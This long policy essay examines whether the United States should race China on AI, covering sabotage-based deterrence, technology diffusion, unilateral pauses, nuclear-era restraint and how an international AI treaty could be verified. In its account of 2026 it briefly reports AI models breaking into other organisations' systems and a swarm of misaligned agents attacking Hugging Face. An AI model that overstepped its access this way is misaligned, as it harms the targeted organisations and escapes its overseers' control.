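If the prize is worth ten times the investment, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 per cent of the time to deter a rival. If the punishment were instead a nuclear war that did a hundred times as much harm as the prize is worth, a 1 per cent chance of it would be enough.

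Critics including David Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could detect a bid for dominance in time or agree on what counts as one. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and much of it could come from better algorithms that leave no trace outside the lab. If states respond only when AI can improve itself without human help, they might learn of it with only weeks left to act. An earlier threshold would give them more time but would also cover ordinary commercial work.

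A government that attacked every project its spies flagged as a bid for dominance could mostly hit harmless ones. Suppose that one of 21 large projects is a real bid, and that a spy agency has a 90 per cent chance of flagging it and a 10 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. On average, the agency would raise 0.9 correct alarms and two false ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

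Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worry most about escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, each side has reason to wait because it can still retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike before its rival finishes. The target would be in a nuclear-armed country, which might respond with force. States would also react to the threat by hiding, dispersing and fortifying their data centres, making them even harder to detect and sabotage.

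MAIM also conflicts with good security. It works only if foreign spies can see into a lab and reach its systems, and a lab at RAND's fifth level would keep them out. MAIM would therefore require each government to secure its models against terrorists while leaving them exposed to its main rival, and no government is likely to choose that.

One argument for MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) is that states would have reasons to sabotage a project they feared even without a doctrine, so clear warnings might be safer than surprise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that carefully designed deterrence could help. But MAIM depends on the belief that the first superintelligence will bring domination, and a government that believes this may decide to speed up its own project and hide it.

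### Putting AI to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a major technology through their whole economy than from inventing it first or dominating the new industry that makes it. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook the other powers economically, and Ding credits this to its wide use of machine tools and standardised parts. The United States had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the new methods to each factory. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding points to the faster spread of computers through American business to explain why it did not.

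If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a few months early matters little to national power, because the benefits arrive over decades. Funding technical colleges and helping small firms and public offices use existing models would do more. Ding has found China much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so Americans have reason to be less alarmed by impressive Chinese models. China's AI+ plan suggests that its leaders have noticed the problem.

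Three historical cases are too few to establish a general rule, and none of them involved a technology that might do its own research. Electricity took decades to change factories because people had to redesign them, and capable AI might do much of that redesigning itself. Ding's argument is therefore stronger if people still have to learn to use AI than if there is an intelligence explosion, the scenario that most worries advocates of speed.

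A country can adopt AI without a rival's consent or a lead over that rival, and a shortage of chips may limit adoption more than a shortage of ideas. As ChinaTalk notes, even a stolen model takes a great deal of computing to run for millions of people. Adoption also creates security risks, because attackers and faulty models have more ways to harm a hospital that relies on AI. A country that adopts AI quickly needs to invest in resilience at the same rate.

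### Which measures work with speed, and which replace it?

| Measure | Relation to speed | Effect on the security dilemma | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Complement it by widening a lead, or replace it by making room to slow down | Sharpen it | Allies and countries that host data centres |
| Weight security | Complements it by protecting a lead, at some cost in pace | Small, through added secrecy | AI companies |
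| Early access for defenders | Complements it | Small, if the model stays with defenders | AI companies and software makers |
| Patching, backups and DNA screening | Replace part of it | Ease it | Operators at home, DNA sellers everywhere |
| MAIM | Replaces it as a way to stop a rival's project | Sharpens it most | Nobody, but rivals' projects have to be visible |
| Adoption | Replaces it as a source of economic strength | Small, except in the military | Schools, firms and public offices |

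Speed is therefore not the only defence against most of the dangers that officials name, including cyberattacks, theft and economic decline. The claim that it is the only defence is hardest to dismiss when the danger is a rival country's superintelligence that could overcome any defence. Chip controls might delay its development and sabotage might interrupt it, but both also give the rival more reason to build it.

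A government would want the measures that frighten a rival least even if China had no AI industry, because they would protect the United States from criminals and from its own labs' mistakes. They also make a slower pace less dangerous. But they take years and depend on thousands of hospitals, utilities and software maintainers, whereas a government can announce a chip rule in a day. None of them makes an American lab's own systems safe, so Rendall and colleagues want Washington to work on AI safety both alone and with other countries.

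## Can a country slow down without an agreement?

Chip controls and stronger networks make a slower pace less dangerous, but a government still has to decide whether to slow down when its rival has promised nothing. It could give up part of its lead to be more careful. It could publicly announce a brief slowdown and extend it only if the rival slows down too. Or it could adopt domestic rules that make its labs safer without delaying them much.

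### Spending part of a lead

Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival and stops developing AI for two months. If the rival works independently at the leader's old pace, the lead falls to four months and stays there once the leader resumes.

The result is different if the rival relies partly on copying. Suppose it makes 0.4 months of progress each month through its own work and also closes a tenth of the gap by copying the leader. When the gap is six months, copying adds 0.6, so the rival keeps pace with the leader and the gap stays the same. If the leader then stops for two months, the rival gains one month in the first but only 0.9 in the second, because it has less left to copy, and the gap falls to 4.1 months. After the leader resumes, copying adds too little for the rival to keep up, and within a year the gap grows back to about 5.5 months.

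A rival's own work can also get faster. The table compares four invented rivals, with every lead in months.

| Rival | Lead after a two-month pause | Lead a year later | Lead on that date with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, at the leader's pace | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Partly copying | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Partly copying, with its own work sped up from 0.4 to 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Independent, a quarter faster than the leader | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

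The pause shortens the lead by two months against an independent rival, but by only about half a month against one that copies. In the last two rows, most of the lost lead comes from the rival's faster growth, which the pause caused only if the rival sped up because it saw an opportunity. A rival that stole the leader's finished model during the pause would eliminate the lead in every row.

Leakage therefore makes it harder for a country to extend its lead, but also means that it loses less of that lead by slowing down. Even so, a country that is a few months ahead can't delay for long without losing its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety work. The American lead is probably four to eight months. Even the copying rival in the example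 would overtake a leader that stopped for about nine months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so he considers an international deal likely to be necessary. A country that slows down alone has time for a few months of testing, or to secure its model weights, but not for the delays that Amodei and Lifland have in mind.

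### Moving first and waiting for an answer

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a procedure for conditional restraint in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites its rival to reciprocate in a way the rival chooses. The rival must be able to verify the concession, and the first side must still be able to defend itself after making it. If the rival responds well, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance, and can then try again.

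In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that rivals can sometimes limit themselves without even announcing it. In tacit bargaining, as he described it, each side keeps to a limit because it expects the other to recognise the same one. The limit has to be conspicuous. "No nuclear weapons" held throughout the Korean War, but under "only small nuclear weapons" the two sides would have argued about what counts as small. By the same reasoning, a rival could more easily recognise "no AI system trains its successor without human oversight" than "four-fifths of the usual pace".

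Lifland's own proposal is a form of conditional restraint, though it starts with a much larger step than Osgood would have advised. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

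How much of its lead a country would lose by making such an offer depends on how long it waits for an answer. Against the independent rival in the example, a one-month trial would shorten the lead by one month. It would be harder to know whether China had answered. From outside, a lab that has stopped training a model may look much like one preparing its next training run, so each side might hold back without the other noticing.

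China could also be the first to propose that both countries slow down. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, points out that China is well placed to do this if fear of China is all that stops the United States from restricting AI.

### Rules that cost little speed

A country can adopt some domestic rules even if its rivals don't, because the burden is so small. A government can require labs to assess their models' risks, report serious incidents and give outside evaluators access. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

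A rule can also place little burden on companies because it changes little of what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not fully kept this promise because they have intellectual property to hide. He also doubts that requiring companies to write risk reports would restrain one that wanted to get around the requirement.

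A waiting period has a more direct effect on speed. Under this rule, a lab may not use a much more capable new model to develop future ones until a set time has passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Assuming that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These medians are uncertain, but a delay of that size could use up much of the American lead if China didn't adopt the same rule. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

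Publishing safety research may help a country even if its rival publishes nothing in return. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States would benefit if Chinese labs used American methods for controlling AI, because those labs would be less likely to lose control of their systems. It limits this advice to research on alignment and control. Such research is not always easy to separate from other AI research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

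The Trump administration has already delayed American models without asking China to do the same. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open models from the framework behind these restrictions. Delaying a release does little to reduce a country's technical lead, but these decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that the United States can't accept any delay unless China does too.

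### What the companies did in 2026

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, rather than asking their employers to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

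That summer, both companies paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Center for American Progress reported that they largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's pause lasted just over two weeks, and it began releasing the model concerned, GPT-6 Astra, soon afterwards. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards.

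Amodei's essay of 12 September went further than the letter. He said he had changed his mind for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in permanent outside evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
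3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, because the other two depend on other people. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supported chip controls because he had set the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown.

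The heads of rival companies mostly agreed with him in public. Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and said the labs need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his own plan for an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. OpenAI therefore matched the step that slows a company least. None of these replies gave a date for stopping any training, and Trump rejected a slowdown altogether.

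OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

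A delay can considerably weaken a company's position in its market and still do little to slow the technology. Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He reasoned that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is paused, Lifland's modelling suggests that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

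Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the company had been listed for less than two weeks and one day's trading is weak evidence. By early December, no rival appears to have announced a matching delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. So the best-known advocate of slowing down accepts much of premise 2 of the speed argument, but disagrees about how cautious a leader can be.

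These pauses are weak evidence about what states can do. When Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI and Google carry on, so the American lead hardly changes and Beijing has little to respond to. The companies acted for their own reasons and do not appear to have made any pause conditional on a Chinese one. The summer pauses were also too short to test whether a rival would follow. They do show that a leading lab can stop part of its work for a few weeks without losing its leading position.

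### Three cases of nuclear-age restraint

Governments have held back without a binding agreement before, with mixed results. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. It invited the United States and Britain to do the same, but both kept testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The suspension would start on 31 October, when talks on a treaty were due to open in Geneva. All three countries hurried through more tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November. All three then stopped testing for nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors.

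The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin and with almost no warning. It had secretly prepared more than 50 tests, which it carried out in little more than two months. One was the largest explosion people have ever set off. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. But in June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground.

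President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons in November 1969. He ended the American programme except for defensive research, and ordered the army to destroy its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that if the United States perfected a cheap weapon, poorer states could copy it. The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The convention bans the weapons but does not provide for inspections.

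The Soviet Union signed the convention, then greatly expanded its own secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. The United States had in fact given up its biological weapons, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their work better.

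Restraint without a treaty worked best in 1991. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, President George H. W. Bush worried that a collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical ones off its ships. He asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to respond. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, went further in January 1992. These promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, took thousands of weapons out of service. But there were no inspections, Russia kept far more tactical weapons than the United States did, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

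| | Test moratorium | Biological weapons | 1991 initiatives | Slower AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what the United States gave up | High for new warhead designs | Low | Low and falling | High for companies, disputed for defence |
| Protection it kept | Large nuclear arsenal | Nuclear arsenal | Long-range nuclear weapons | Nuclear arsenal and existing AI |
| What it could see of its rival | Large tests, but not preparations | Very little | Some withdrawals, but not stocks | Large data centres, but little research |
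| Rival's response | Matched, then broke out | Cheated | Mostly matched | Unknown |

In all three cases the United States could risk being wrong because it kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Those weapons would also protect it during an AI slowdown if Fearon is right that AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence. If a superintelligence could overcome it, a rival's secret AI programme would be far more dangerous than the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was.

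A country that slowed down on AI would give up more than Nixon did. His own advisers barely wanted the weapons he gave up, whereas AI companies earn billions from the technology and armies want more of it. A country would lose less if it restricted only the kinds of AI that its government has its own reasons to avoid. Amodei, for example, thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement. A government that agreed with him would give up little by banning this at home, even if China allowed it.

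The biggest problem may be that a country can't see much of what its rivals are doing. American instruments could detect a large nuclear test but not the months of preparation for it, and the preparation gave the Soviet Union its advantage. AI research is more like the preparation than the test. A country could visibly stop its largest training runs while its researchers improved their methods, then resume the runs with better methods.

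The 1991 case is encouraging in one respect. Both governments feared that weapons would slip out of anyone's control, which gave each a reason to act whatever it thought of the other. The risk of losing control of AI could have the same effect, but only if leaders in both countries take it as seriously as Bush took the risk of loose warheads.

### Would caution hand the lead to someone less careful?

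Grace argues that people who worry about AI were too quick to dismiss slowing it down, as if that were a radical idea. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Many countries have barely pursued genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against a dangerous type of streptococcus, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

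Grace's examples show that economic pressure doesn't make a technology inevitable. They are less reassuring about military rivalry, since few governments feared that a rival could defeat them by cloning humans. She also lists biological weapons, but the Soviet Union showed that a country can publicly accept a norm while secretly breaking it.

The most serious objection, which Grace takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that the people who respond to calls for caution are the ones who were already careful. If they slow down, less careful people will build superintelligence first. Suppose a careful country has a 60 per cent chance of building it before a careless rival. If the careful country wins, it has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its system; if the rival wins, the chance is 20 per cent. Assuming only the winner's system can do harm, the overall risk of losing control is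 11 per cent. Now suppose the careful country pauses for long enough to make its own system perfectly safe, but its chance of coming first falls to 30 per cent. The overall risk rises to 14 per cent, because the careless rival is now more likely to win.

The answer changes if the careful country has a comfortable lead. If the same pause reduced its chance of coming first only to 55 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 9 per cent. The answer also changes if the rival uses the safety research done during the pause. If the careful country's chance of coming first is 30 per cent, the pause lowers the overall risk as long as that research brings the rival's own risk below about 16 per cent.

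In Grace's model of this second possibility, the rival puts everything into speed, and a country that puts everything into safety has no chance of coming first. But half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival. For the values she chooses, the country should still put everything into safety, because a half-safe rival is better than an even race between two unsafe projects. She admits that her models probably aren't very good, and the result depends on the rival adopting what it learns. Chinese labs already use some methods that began partly as Western safety research, such as training models on human feedback, but they had a commercial reason to adopt them. They might ignore a safeguard that only made their models slower.

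The objection also assumes that the country slowing down is the more careful one. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders probably fear a rushed American model more than anything their own labs might build. If so, officials in Beijing can use the same objection to justify not slowing down.

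## Could an agreement to slow AI be verified and enforced?

If a government fears that a rival will be careless, it gains little from a promise it can't check. An agreement to slow AI would therefore need a way for each party to verify that the others comply, and a way to deal with any party that cheats.

### What outsiders can see

Developing AI takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy and hide data and algorithms, but computing power comes from physical chips. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore expect computing power to be the easiest of the three to control.

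Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms make most of the memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures and notes that China's own chip industry is a partial exception. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new AI chips as they left.

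Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND-led working paper, that inspectors would have to check both that declared chips do what their owners claim and that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones.

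### How inspectors could check

The simplest tool is a register of advanced AI chips. In the version that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes, each state gives an international body the location and unique identifier of each of its chips. Inspectors can then visit, count the chips and install cameras. They could also use tamper-evident seals, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares to the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart think that states could start such inspections immediately if they let the inspectors in.

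A chip can also help prove its location. Trusted servers around the world send it a signal, and it answers using a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal being sent is at most 1,000 kilometres from that server. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. However, anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place.

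*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce these checks within about a year. The paper focuses on American export controls, but the same checks could help monitor an agreement.

A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The casing destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

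Monitoring the network between chips could help detect training, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes, which takes almost four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Ordinary training needs thousands of these exchanges, whereas sending a finished model's text to customers needs very little capacity.

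Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The chips could still run existing models, but linking many groups to train a large model would be inefficient. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Its weakness is that researchers keep developing training methods that need less communication.

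Inspectors could check what a data centre has computed by asking the owner to declare every job, then repeating a sample and comparing the results. Power meters would help show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. But repeating a job requires the owner's code and data, so the two governments would first need a data centre that both trusted to keep this material secret.

People can reveal what instruments miss, including secret research. Suppose 500 people work on a forbidden project and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 92 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 10 per cent. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and a government would choose loyal staff, but a large secret project is still much more likely to be exposed than a small one.

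The table combines judgements from Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Scher and colleagues.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Declared chips that disappear | Chips that nobody declared | Yes, if states and chipmakers share records |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips, tampering | What the chips compute, unless inspectors see more than the hardware | Yes, with access |
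| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location and, later, its use | Activity on chips whose security the owner has broken | Two to five years for versions that could resist a state |
| Network taps and bandwidth limits | Large-scale training across many chips | Training that needs little communication | Bandwidth limits nearly, taps not yet |
| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Computing that doesn't match the owner's account | Programs written to fool the test | No, technical problems remain |
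| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, research and false declarations | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Large sites, chip purchases, some secret projects | Small sites and much research | Already in use |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be feasible even if governments needed them very soon, although most of the methods they describe need years of research. Scher and Thiergart expect physical inspection to make up for missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments would accept even at their most secret sites. An early agreement would therefore require more intrusive inspection than a later one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*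 (2026) still calls the technology "unevenly mature in practice".

### A complete draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who advocate a halt, have drafted a full treaty with commentary on each article. They think governments should prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. A government that wanted only a slowdown would set looser limits but could use many of the same provisions.

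Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement and might later join the council. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either the United States or China.

The main limits concern training, measured in basic calculations, or operations:

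- More than 10²⁴ operations: illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴: legal if an American and a Chinese inspector at the site both approve in writing.
- Less than 10²²: legal without permission.

The draft would cap further training of existing models at a lower level, 10²³ operations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024, so the draft would ban new models as large as some that labs had already built, though people could keep using the old ones.

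Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Those figures also show how thorough inspectors would have to be at declared sites. Sixteen chips running for two years provide about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so its owner could complete an illegal training run by hiding 4 per cent of one month's use, or a third of 1 per cent of a year's use.

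Developers can also improve AI by finding better methods, without using more computing power. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and training across scattered sites, but not research on applications such as drug discovery. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

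A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, which apparently means that China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The other side could at least treat a veto as evidence of cheating.

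Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. If a country still pursued superintelligence, others could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. These threats might deter a small country, but between the United States and China they carry the same risk of escalation as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each could more credibly threaten to resume development if it caught the other cheating.

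This penalty depends on how much warning each side gets. Suppose training a superintelligence took 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft's limit. A country that expelled the inspectors and used 100,000 H100 chips could finish in about four months, or in 12 days with a million chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that governments could add, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

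They accept that neither government would sign the draft now, so they also suggest proceeding in stages. The two countries would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. Only then would the two countries negotiate limits and test inspections. The incident channel from September 2026 resembles part of this sequence, but neither government has announced a plan to give notice of training runs.

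### Objections and replies

A limit on computing weakens as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in under two at the fast one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to track ever smaller clusters.

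That is why the draft restricts research, but restrictions on research are the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that studies of how to detect such work could also teach people how to hide it. So verification could probably slow progress in algorithms but is unlikely to stop it entirely.

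Hidden chips would also make an agreement harder to verify. Smugglers have already brought so many chips into China that the gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates would be enough for a very large project. Many of these chips may be in ordinary data centres that China would have to declare. Any that it kept hidden would still need power and staff. They would also become outdated within a few years, and would be hard to replace secretly if inspectors tracked all new production. These constraints would hinder a long secret project more than a quick one.

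Governments would also suspect inspectors of spying. The draft would let inspectors examine code and data at a site but not take storage devices away. Harack and colleagues propose a more secure option, a neutral data centre that both governments verify. It would run only agreed programs and report only whether a job broke the rules. Until such a centre exists, a country that wants to prove its compliance has to reveal more than it would like.

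Military secrecy is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but a cheating government would then have an obvious place to hide its chips. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to remain very difficult to verify even after five years' work. An agreement on training could leave weapons out, because a drone that runs a model doesn't have the computing power to train a frontier one. But it would have to cover military data centres, which might have enough computing power to do so.

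An agreement between only the United States and China would eventually fail as other countries caught up, which Scher and colleagues think would probably take a couple of years. They expect most countries to join because only members could buy chips. Restricting chip sales this way depends on Taiwan, whose political status makes it hard to include in a treaty. But there is a precedent, because Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

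Members might also leave. The draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and to have its AI chips removed or destroyed before it leaves. A country that leaves to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up its chips first. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be much harder to punish.

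The last objection is that officials who can monitor every large computer and track researchers could abuse that power, and that the draft gives two governments a veto over everyone else's AI. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence could gain far more power than any inspector. This is a good reply for someone who thinks superintelligence may come soon, but someone who doubts that would see real surveillance being accepted to prevent a speculative danger.

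### Is racing making restraint harder?

Barnett, who also worked on the draft, lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI later, even if they wanted to. He thinks some are reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies or a government's refusal to allow inspections. In his view, the spread of chips or of methods for training AI across many sites would be difficult to reverse, and better algorithms and dangerous models would be almost impossible to take back.

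An agreement would be harder to verify once a lab had trained a dangerous model. Labs may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model, but anyone who has a copy might run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte. If a lab trained a model that could automate AI research, its government would have no reliable way to prove to others that the lab had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters as well as training on large ones.

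Racing can bring these changes sooner. Labs rushing to automate AI research may create a model of this kind before anyone has agreed on limits. Governments that expect a future agreement may stockpile chips in secret, and hostility makes inspections harder to accept. If a government builds a lead before negotiating, an agreement may no longer work by the time it wants one.

But racing isn't responsible for all of this. Companies would look for better algorithms even without a foreign rival, and academics would publish some of them. Racing can also preserve some of the conditions for restraint. Export controls keep chips in fewer countries, and methods spread more slowly when labs keep them secret. But the controls could also lead China to build a separate chip industry, which would give inspectors more factories to watch.

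Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return, but concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply at almost any date, so it is a weak guide to timing. However, the first steps he recommends are fairly cheap. Governments could track chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it, fund research on monitoring, and share the locations of large data centres. These steps would not slow a lab's research much, so an advocate of speed could support them too.

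### What the nuclear precedents suggest

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of nuclear technology. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

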